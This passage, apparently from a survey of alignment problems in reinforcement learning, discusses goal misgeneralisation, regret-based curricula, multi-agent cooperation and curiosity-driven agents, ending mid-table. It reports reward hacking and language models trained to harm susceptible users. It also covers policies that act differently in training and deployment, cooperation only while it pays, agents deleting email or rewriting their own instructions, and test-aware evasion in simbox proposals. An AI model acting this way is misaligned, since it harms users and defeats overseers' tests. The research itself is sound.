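Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared the two objectives in three games on a small grid. For each game, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

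| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

They tested two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the usual generator, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels, such as removing a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce new distinguishing levels only from distinguishing levels already in the store.

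In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The adversary found these rare levels and used them far more often than the generator produced them. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, produced the intended goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

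Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training eventually produced the right goal if it ran beyond 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

How easily an agent can perceive the proxy also affects whether it learns the intended goal. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When the researchers gave each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust too. Repeating the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. In the warehouse, a bright green lamp may similarly be easier to learn than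 a doorway that looks different in every building.

Some of the better agents still failed when the cheese was in particular squares. Replay also cannot select a level that the generator never produces. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, agents learned the intended goal even though the original generator made no levels that distinguished the two goals. The editing tool must therefore be able to change whatever distinguishes them.

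### When regret is hard to estimate

Keys and Chests exposed a weakness. Nobody normally knows the best possible return in a level, so the researchers' general-purpose estimate was

estimated regret = best return so far in this level − current average return

Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests. The agent wastes time collecting all the keys and earns 1.5, when the best possible return is 2.8. If it has never earned more than 1.6 there, its estimated regret is 0.1 and its true regret is 1.3. The adversary then tends to choose levels with many chests, where a lucky run produces a higher estimate. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training, apparently because editing levels led it further toward those with misleadingly high scores. Calculating regret exactly worked, but it required checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests, and such a calculation is infeasible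 for a warehouse.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, similarly criticize this estimate because the agent is least likely to have had a single good run on the hardest levels. Their alternative compares the agent's final result with the best result its value function predicted during the run. If the robot's value function predicts 0.9 as it approaches a lamp and the robot then earns nothing, the level scores about 0.9, even if the robot has never earned anything there. This produced better maze-solving agents than earlier estimates did, including in mazes where a few levels require finding a key to unlock a door.

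Mead and colleagues tested ability rather than learned goals, and one of their safeguards could make it harder to teach the intended goal. A value function can assign too high a value to an impossible level, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A robot that always goes to the lamp never solves a building with the lamp in the wrong place, so the safeguard would discard the building the robot needs to train on. Learnability, another common score, has the same problem. It is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest for levels the agent solves half the time and zero for those it never solves.

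All these scores therefore depend on the agent sometimes achieving the intended goal by accident. A mouse that wanders a little will occasionally find the cheese, which may be why the simple estimate worked in the cheese mazes. For the warehouse, engineers could use a conventional route planner that knows where the door is. It could confirm that a building is solvable and estimate the best return without relying on the robot.

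### Where the levels and the rewards come from

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, though not that anyone knows the proxy in advance. If the simulator draws each lamp as part of its door, no adversary can separate them. Engineers who did not suspect that lamps were the proxy would have to make almost every feature of the building adjustable, and they would still miss some. Simulators, learned world models and other agents in the same world can all provide varied situations, but each leaves some features fixed.

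The other assumption is that the reward is right in distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual, so the reward may be least reliable there. A sensor on the loading door counts parcels correctly wherever the lamp hangs, but a reward model trained on people's comparisons might reward the wrong deliveries. If every clip they compared showed a lamp above the door, the model could have learned to reward deliveries to lamps. The lamp-seeking robot would then have no regret under that reward, so the adversary would have nothing to correct.

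A flawed reward can also make the adversary harmful. If the robot can get a parcel counted twice, the best possible score includes double counting, so a robot that doesn't double count has high regret in every building where it could. The adversary would choose those buildings and so train the robot to double count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels, which would make those methods more like inverse reward design.

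Language models could widen the choice of levels. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had one write training levels for an agent that plays Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat. The process repeats four steps:

1. The system picks an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring levels with high learnability.
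2. The language model reads a description of that level and the agent's success rates, then describes a new level suited to the agent's current skills.
3. It writes the new level as a program, which can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and rules such as how much damage an attack does.
4. The system discards programs that do not run and adds the rest to the agent's training.

The agent spent a fifth of its training in the normal game. Its average return there was 17% higher than with the best earlier method, and it sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never did. The agent itself learned from experience, so the human prior was confined to the level designer, much as it was to the judge in Motif.

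Mitsides and colleagues chose levels for their difficulty, not to separate goals. But a language model can distinguish doors from lamps, so engineers could prompt it to list everything that usually accompanies a loading door and to design buildings in which each item is missing or misplaced. The list would probably include lamps, signs and ramps. It might omit a pattern of pixels or a slight echo that only the robot had detected. Regret-based selection does not require anyone to identify the proxy, so the two methods could complement each other.

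The Craftax experiment also had a problem with its reward. The game gives frequent small rewards for eating, gathering resources and similar actions, and the agent collected these instead of pursuing the goal of each new level. This also misled the language model, which could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for completing the level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the normal game. Anyone who generates thousands of levels has to make sure that each one rewards the intended goal enough for the agent to pursue it.

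### The order of training

Curricula such as this one teach an agent a series of intermediate goals, and the agent may keep some of them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with a different object. Often the maze also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

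The researchers then put each agent in 276 test environments containing different pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per environment. Although many of the objects were new to the agent, its choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object, like chess ratings. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences about things it never encountered in training, even though no one chose those preferences.

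Shape generally influenced the preferences more than colour, and black had the weakest influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. The preferences also depended on every stage of training. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it little about the new one. For example, an agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

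Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of training. Let φ list an object's features and w hold the agent's learned values. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses features with each other. Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a target, 1/τ:

w ← w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

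For example, suppose that all features are equally strong, the agent never confuses them, and the target is 2. If all values start at 0, training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. If the agent already values red at 1, a red cross starts out worth 1, so red and cross need to rise by only 0.5 each.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
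| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first goal's values persist because nothing in the second stage lowers them. Order matters only when the goals share a feature, as Brown and Young also observed in their agents.

For the warehouse robot, the model suggests that engineers should separate doors from lamps early. If the robot first trains in buildings where every door has a lamp, it learns to value doors and lamps at 1 each. If the engineers then remove the lamps, the door's value rises to 2 but the lamp's stays at 1. If the robot instead trains without lamps first, the door already has a value of 2 when the first lamp appears, so the robot learns nothing about lamps. Engineers who have already made the mistake should put lamps where there are no doors instead of removing them, because in Brown and Young's full model, a distractor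 that the agent is likely to visit loses value during training, whereas an absent object keeps its value.

Regret-based training partly conflicts with this advice. An untrained robot has high regret in almost every building, so an adversary that maximizes regret won't particularly favor distinguishing buildings until the robot has begun to rely on lamps. The method still worked in the cheese mazes, perhaps because the distinguishing levels there contained the proxy in the wrong place. Including some distinguishing levels from the start would be an easy precaution. This would be harder for an agent that sets its own tasks, because the agent would choose their order.

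The evidence that order matters is limited, however. Brown and Young's full model correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right 87.10% of the time, and one that used only the last stage was right 77.28% of the time. Which stages an agent has trained on therefore seems to matter much more than their order. The study also used one learning algorithm, one kind of network and at most two stages, and trained only one agent on each sequence.

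### Cues that misbehaviour will pay

An agent can also learn to pursue the intended goal in some situations and something else in others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied this in 11 safety-trained language models. The researchers trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a judge model that predicted a simulated user's satisfaction. Half the users gave better ratings to responses that encouraged something harmful or flattered their opinions. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's responses were to those users than to the others.

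In one environment, the model acted as a therapist and its instructions openly described some users as insecure and easily persuaded. Larger models did less harm there, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In two others, the model was a general assistant that had to infer from a user's writing which responses would earn a high rating. Larger models did more harm in both, with correlations of 0.81 for personal advice and 0.72 for political questions.

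To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the personal advice environment more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough alone to remove the link between model size and greater harm. Results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also explicitly described vulnerable users and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to an explicit warning and at noticing and exploiting a subtle cue.

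These results apply only partly to agents trained from scratch. In the therapy environment, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training did about as much harm as the smallest safety-trained models. The researchers conclude that safety training protected the larger models by making harmful responses too rare for reinforcement learning to find and reward. The warehouse robot lacks this protection because it starts by trying almost anything, and it cannot benefit from being told its role. But if reckless driving earned more reward whenever the supervisor was away, the robot could learn to exploit a subtle cue, such as the sound of the supervisor's radio.

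Several models showed no extra harm towards the susceptible users before training but differed widely in this by the end. Most existing safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become harmful. Engineers would therefore have to repeat their tests during and after training in each new environment.

The most troublesome cue would be one that distinguishes training from deployment. Suppose simulated camera images are perfectly sharp and real ones are slightly grainy. A policy that carries parcels to doors when the images are sharp and to lamps when they are grainy would earn full reward in every simulated building, including those with misplaced lamps. The robot could follow this policy without knowing what training is. The policy would have no regret anywhere in the simulator, so the minimax guarantee would not rule it out. Engineers could add grain to the simulated images,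 but they would also have to find and remove every other difference between the simulator and the real world.

Training does not reward such a split, so a simple robot would have no particular reason to learn it. A more capable agent might learn it if it had acquired its own goal and could predict that revealing that goal in training would lead engineers to change it. The maze agents were far too simple for this. The language models in Eshuijs and colleagues' study distinguished between kinds of users, which is a related skill, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell when they were being trained.

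An agent that keeps learning in the real building is less prone to this problem, because delivering parcels to a lamp there would reduce its reward. But it would correct the mistake only after taking some parcels to the emergency exit, and it would need a count of real deliveries as reliable as the simulator's.

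## Training among other agents to produce cooperative behaviour

Engineers can vary the other agents in a simulated building as well as the positions of its doors and lamps. If the warehouse robot trained among other robots and received more reward when it worked well with them, it might learn to cooperate without any human data. It might not come to care what happens to them, though, since a skilled partner may help only while doing so increases its own reward.

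### Uncertain stakes in one another's reward

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses a version in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player loses 2. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does.

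Repeating the game changes this. After each round in training, the game had a 10% chance of ending, so it lasted ten rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until its opponent defects, a player who always cooperates earns 20 points on average, and one who always defects earns 4. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning agents that train together usually end up defecting every time, because they rarely meet a partner that rewards cooperation.

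In each training game, Baker randomly set how much of its reward each agent shared with the other. The agents saw only a noisy version of these shares, along with how noisy it was. If an agent couldn't tell from this whether it was playing with a friend or a rival, it had to work it out from the other's behaviour.

Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where they could see that they had no stake in each other's reward. They still cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty during training was important, as agents that knew they shared reward equally never learned to reciprocate.

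In a three-player version, agents usually cooperated with a player they had only watched if that player had cooperated with others. They were less reliable when they had to track two players' reputations.

Baker also tested a physical simulation called Oasis, in which three agents need food to survive but there is only enough for two. Agents trained with random stakes died less often than selfish ones, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. The other two had formed a team and mostly kept it away from the food. Warehouse robots could likewise learn to cooperate with each other at the workers' expense.

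### Populations with varied social preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, wrote concern for others directly into the reward and studied which mixture of agents did best. They described how a group divides its rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with a target of 45° wants equal shares, and one with a target of 90° wants everything to go to the others. Each agent then maximised

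own reward − w × |target − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples stops regrowing once an agent eats its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

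| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: group reward | Equality | Cleanup: group reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In the populations of pure altruists, a few agents ended up taking most of the apples while the rest worked for them. This happened because every agent preferred the others to have the reward, but some agents had to receive it. Varied populations avoided this split. Their median reward was 27.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 in uniform populations.

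McKee and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, but their comparison doesn't fully separate variety from the average level of concern. The varied populations did best with an average target of 75°, but the researchers trained no uniform population at that target. They trained both kinds at 45°, and the group rewards were similar. Strong but incomplete concern for others may therefore explain much of the benefit.

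Agents with higher targets left more last apples uneaten and cleaned more of the river. But the researchers built in this concern for others, much as Byrnes hopes to build in social drives. The agents did not acquire it from training with other agents.

### Meeting strangers

Agents that cooperate with the partners they trained with may behave differently with others. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built 21 games and about 85 test scenarios to measure this (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). Agents train together in a game and then play it with unfamiliar agents. In some scenarios the unfamiliar agents are a minority, and in others they are the majority and have their own conventions. In another test, every player is a copy of the same agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

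The researchers compared agents trained on their own reward with agents trained on the whole group's reward. The group-reward agents did worse overall. In games such as Stag Hunt, they had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But they were the only agents that learned to play Melting Pot's version of Cleanup significantly better than chance. Unfamiliar agents also usually earned more alongside them than alongside selfish agents.

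Melting Pot's main score counts only the reward of the agents being tested, so an agent can score well by exploiting strangers. Leibo and colleagues report the strangers' reward as a secondary measure. That measure is more useful for predicting how an agent would treat people, though a high score on it may reflect skill rather than concern for the strangers.

### Working with people without human data

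Building a realistic training partner for AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, required a few recordings of people. Two studies using Overcooked, the two-player cooking game, suggest that artificial experience can sometimes replace such recordings.

Early results were discouraging. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that agents trained without human data played very well with themselves but far worse with a simulated person. Two agents that always train together can settle on an arbitrary convention, such as walking clockwise round a counter, and then get stuck when a new partner walks the other way.

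Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed this with a method called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each with a copy of itself. They differ only in their random starting weights, but they settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives partners with three levels of skill.
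3. Freeze all these partners and train a new agent to play well with every one of them.

Including the unskilled partners in training more than doubled the number of dishes the new agent and a simulated person delivered together. The pair averaged 10.6 dishes per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners.

The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most dishes. Participants also preferred it to every alternative, including an agent that had trained with an imitation of human players.

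That agent had still learned to play only in the kitchens it trained in. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent trained only with itself, but in layouts from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different ones.

A simpler game shows why this can help. Two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, one pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. An agent from one pair may then fail with an agent from the other. If the squares and starting positions change every game, a fixed rule is no longer enough. In a layout they had never seen, agents trained on these changing layouts earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with unfamiliar partners, close to the 0.955 for perfect play.

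Jha and colleagues also tested their cooking agents with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. Although these agents had never seen either kitchen, they scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. They scored lower than agents trained there with E3T, the strongest existing method. Yet people rated them more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and bumped into them least often. A version with extra practice in the test kitchen received significantly higher overall ratings than E3T.

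The researchers suggest that their agents scored lower than E3T partly because the agents adapted to people with poor strategies. A warehouse manager who judged robots only by parcels per hour might therefore choose the one that workers like less.

These results show that an agent can learn to coordinate with people without human data, at least when everyone wants the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where the person and the agent have different goals. The person wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves. The agent spoils this plan because all its training partners pursued the game's reward and so made onion soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee an agent will serve its partner's preferences or welfare. Jha and colleagues note that nobody has established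 whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

### Cooperating only where it pays

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines an agent for which cooperating is the selfish choice in 95% of situations. He considers it a mistake to expect the agent to cooperate in the other 5%, when its interests and its partner's diverge. In his view, the agent learns when cooperation serves its own interests, and more social experience makes it better at judging when it does. He compares this with psychologists who try to teach sociopaths empathy and accidentally teach them to fake it.

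The Overcooked experiments cannot test this, because both players receive the same reward and neither can gain by betraying the other. Baker's experiments can, to some extent. Against a partner that never forgives, betrayal earns 4 points once, while continued cooperation earns 2 points per round. A selfish agent therefore does better by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is above 50%, and in training it was always 90%. The agents' cooperation with their own copies is what Byrnes would expect from selfish agents that had learned the game well. A person who cannot retaliate against a very capable agent is in a similar position to a partner in the last round.

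The best reply is that agents act on what they have learned to value, which can differ from what earns reward. Byrnes makes this point himself. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent that was nearly always rewarded for cooperating might likewise come to value cooperation for its own sake, much as the agents in Keys and Chests went on collecting keys they could not use. Goal misgeneralisation might therefore occasionally work in people's favour.

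One of Baker's results gives this reply some support. The agents would have earned 4 points per round instead of 2 by defecting against the program that always cooperated, with no retaliation. They still defected less against it than against the program that always defected, so they cooperated at least somewhat even when defecting would have earned them more points.

However, an agent that simply copied its partner's last move would behave the same way without any concern for the partner. The habit also might not last. If the agents had kept learning with partners that never retaliate, training would have rewarded them for defecting. Regret-based selection of levels could speed this up, because an agent that cooperates with such a partner has high regret on its own reward. A habit of cooperation is therefore most likely to last in an agent that stops learning after training, but Sutton and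 Javed want to build agents that keep learning.

Byrnes accepts that the right training environment could be part of a solution, together with the right reward function. A social environment could at least teach the agent what other people want, and the reward could then give it a reason to care.

### Growing up in a closed world

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes such a plan. A simbox is a simulated world, cut off from the internet, in which agents grow up together and compete to survive. Cannell expects this competition to make them learn to predict each other's goals. At first the agents seek power and knowledge for themselves, which helps them learn. Their designers then connect what the agents have learned about others' goals to the agents' own motivation, so that they come to want others to succeed.

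That connection is hard to make because nobody knows in advance which part of the network will represent another agent's goals. Like Byrnes, Cannell suggests using a simple built-in detector to find the learned representation. Alternatively, researchers could use interpretability tools to locate the representation in one agent, then use a copy of it as the detector in the next. Agents learn about others in the simulated society, and researchers can test them there, but their concern for others comes from the connection to the learned representation.

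The final test directly addresses Byrnes's 5%. One agent gains enough power to rule its world. It can keep that power at everyone else's expense, or give its life to bring the others back and empower them permanently. Human judges watch from outside, but the agents never receive their scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges.

For this to work, the agents must not suspect they are being tested. Cannell would keep them in worlds without computers, where magic takes the place of advanced technology. This would be far easier with an experience-trained agent than with a language model, which has already read about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Cannell worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind. Designers would have to discourage such beliefs, which have arisen repeatedly in human societies.

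Cannell also calls the change from selfish to altruistic motives tricky, and expects scores to fluctuate as agents grow up. An agent that changes too early may not yet understand others well enough to help them, while a capable selfish agent might resist the change if it comes too late.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes supports building simboxes, but only as an extra layer of protection. His main concern is that the ignorance that keeps an agent contained also makes the test less realistic. Training that produces a kind agent in a world without computers might produce a dangerous one in a world with them. He would therefore use simboxes to check specific theories of how an agent's motives form and how they might fail, rather than adjust designs until one passes.

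Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned as people born two thousand years earlier, despite everything that has changed. But those people shared much the same inherited social drives. No one knows whether an artificial agent's concern for others would be as stable, and a simbox could test this only for changes its designers were willing to let the agent experience.

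## Agents that set their own goals

Until now, people have decided what the warehouse robot practises, either directly or by writing the program that chooses its tasks. A robot that keeps learning for years would eventually run out of tasks that people have written. Some researchers therefore have agents reward themselves for exploring, or invent their own goals. People then no longer choose what the agent aims for, although most alignment methods assume that they do.

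### Rewards for curiosity

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself. The simplest kind pays the agent for being surprised. Its world model predicts the next observation, and the agent earns the size of the error:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. The agents never saw a game's score, yet one version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and another got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suspect that this worked so well because game designers lay out their games to reward curiosity. A warehouse isn't designed to do that, and even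 in some of the Atari games the curious agents did worse than agents acting at random.

Rewarding prediction error creates the well-known noisy-television problem. Nobody can predict the static on an untuned television, so the error never falls and the agent can earn reward forever by watching. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, the agent learned to reach the exit far more slowly. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, since the agent collects reward without learning anything of value. One proposed fix is to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails if the agent can change the channel.

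Another remedy is to reward learning progress, which is how much the error shrinks:

r = error before learning from this step − error afterwards

Suppose the warehouse robot's prediction error in a new aisle falls from 5 to 3 after an update, while its error on a flickering screen stays at 7. The robot will go to the screen if it is rewarded for prediction error, but to the aisle if it is rewarded for learning progress, since its error fell only there.

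Progress is hard to measure from a single step. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. They measured how well each agent's world model had learned the predictable half.

| Reward | Final error on the predictable half |
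|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

A model that guessed grey for every pixel would score √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to the noise in a single measurement. Their method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain however long the world model trains, and subtracts that estimate from the reward. They have tested it only on this grid so far. Even a perfect version would reward the agent for learning anything learnable, including trivial things such as the order in which dust settles on a shelf.

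An agent can also earn reward for its own empowerment, the influence its choices have on later states, measured with the same formula as a person's empowerment. A robot at a junction with four aisles has 2 bits of empowerment. If it gets a key that opens four more routes, it has 3 bits. The robot therefore earns reward for getting the key even if it never delivers anything along the new routes.

### Inventing goals

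A curious agent does not need to have goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that represent, generate and pursue goals of their own. They define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description that the policy takes as input, and R is a function that measures progress towards the goal. For the robot, z might be a target position for a crate, and R might return 1 when the crate is within ten centimetres of it. The agent then repeats a loop:

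1. **Propose.** It draws a goal from a probability distribution over possible goals.
2. **Try.** Its policy chooses actions that depend on both the situation and the goal.
3. **Score.** The goal's own function R supplies the reward.
4. **Keep what teaches.** The agent updates its policy, and shifts the distribution towards goals on which it is improving.

Suppose the robot has three goals. Its success rate has stayed at 99% for parking by shelf four, risen from 20% to 45% for stacking two crates, and stayed at zero for balancing a crate on one corner. If it chooses goals in proportion to recent improvement, it will practise only stacking until it stops improving at it. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a self-made curriculum that progresses from easy goals to harder ones.

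Sutton's Oak programme uses part of this loop. According to his abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, the agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of attaining it, learns behaviour that does so, learns to predict the results, and plans with those predictions. In Sutton's earlier work on such subtasks, the agent keeps its ordinary reward and gets a bonus for reaching the feature, so its self-set goals are a means of earning a reward that somebody else chose. Designers have more control over such an agent than over a purely autotelic one, but they still have to write an ordinary reward that is safe to maximise, which is the problem Byrnes raised.

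*Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to the full loop. A single model invents short programming problems and then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The reward for proposing a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model never solves it. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875, and one that is always solved gets zero. The "zero" in the title means that people supplied no problems for this training. The system still starts from a language model pretrained on human text, which is where it learned what programming problems look like. Sutton and Javed would presumably object to the invented problems too, since Sequoia Capital reports their view that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

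### Where the dangers enter

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can differ in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the designers hope for. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue. With a robot that sets its own goals, for example, the designers might hope for a useful warehouse worker, the algorithm might reward learning progress, and the robot might come to pursue rearranging shelves.

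Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same gaps, but its reward is at least an attempt to write down the objective. A reward for learning progress is only a guess about what kind of process will eventually produce something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy. Their main example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. They count this partly as a success, because much of what people value comes from pursuing things other than reproduction. The precedent is awkward for developers because they would be in evolution's position, and their agents could also come to pursue things other than what was rewarded.

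Each step of the loop carries a different risk. When the agent proposes goals, it may choose some that nobody has reviewed. This would be harder to notice in the robot than in a language model, because the robot's goal z may be a point in a space it learned for itself, with no description in words.

An agent can cause harm while trying out goals. Every agent that learns by trial and error has this problem, but an autotelic agent never finishes exploring and is drawn to situations that nobody has tested. For example, two of Burda and colleagues' curious agents learned to sustain such long Pong rallies that the emulator stopped responding to them. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good behaviour without ever trying catastrophic behaviour. As a simple benchmark, they suggest having an algorithm discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever driving into a wall.

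An agent could develop a drive towards influence when it scores its attempts and decides what to keep. An empowerment reward encourages this drive by design. A reward for learning progress could also produce it, because keys, tools and spare batteries make many further goals attainable, so an agent that collects them has more left to learn. This argument is theoretical, and the experiments described here do not show a self-directed agent trained from scratch seeking influence over people.

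The fourth step also lets the agent's values drift. Brown and Young's maze agents went on valuing features of goals from earlier training, and an agent that sets itself thousands of goals could accumulate many such leftover values in an order nobody planned. Rewarding progress may also cause skills to decay. Once the robot has mastered keeping clear of workers, practising it yields no more progress, so the robot stops practising.

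Finally, an agent can start behaving in ways its safety tests didn't cover. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable. Novel means that an observer who stops learning will find some later output harder to predict, and learnable means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting it. A safety test is like an observer who has stopped learning, so it may not predict an open-ended agent's later behaviour. However, behaviour can be unpredictable without being harmful, as when an agent keeps arranging blocks in new patterns.

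Sheth and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories: unpredictability, control given up for creativity, misalignment, poor traceability, wasted resources, harm to society, and trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety. Of these, poor traceability matters most for repairs. For example, if a small accident in March changed which goals a robot practised until June, engineers may be unable to reproduce the resulting behaviour or find its cause.

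For evidence, they cite reports about OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on a user's computer. One such agent began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its character, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. These incidents show drift in agents that already had human concepts and assigned tasks. They provide less evidence about agents trained from scratch, which have no such file or written instructions.

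### Thirteen agents on an island

Two studies from October 2026 observed related behaviour under controlled conditions. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and the researchers assigned no task. Eko was the language model Claude Opus 4.7 running in an ordinary coding assistant. Its weights never changed, so it could learn only by writing notes in text files. The island reset every hour, but the notes were kept.

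The agents climbed hills, built towers, drew with cubes, bowled with the rock and ran experiments. Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them one-hour tasks and comparing them with 13 new copies.

| | After 30 hours | New copies |
|---|---|---|
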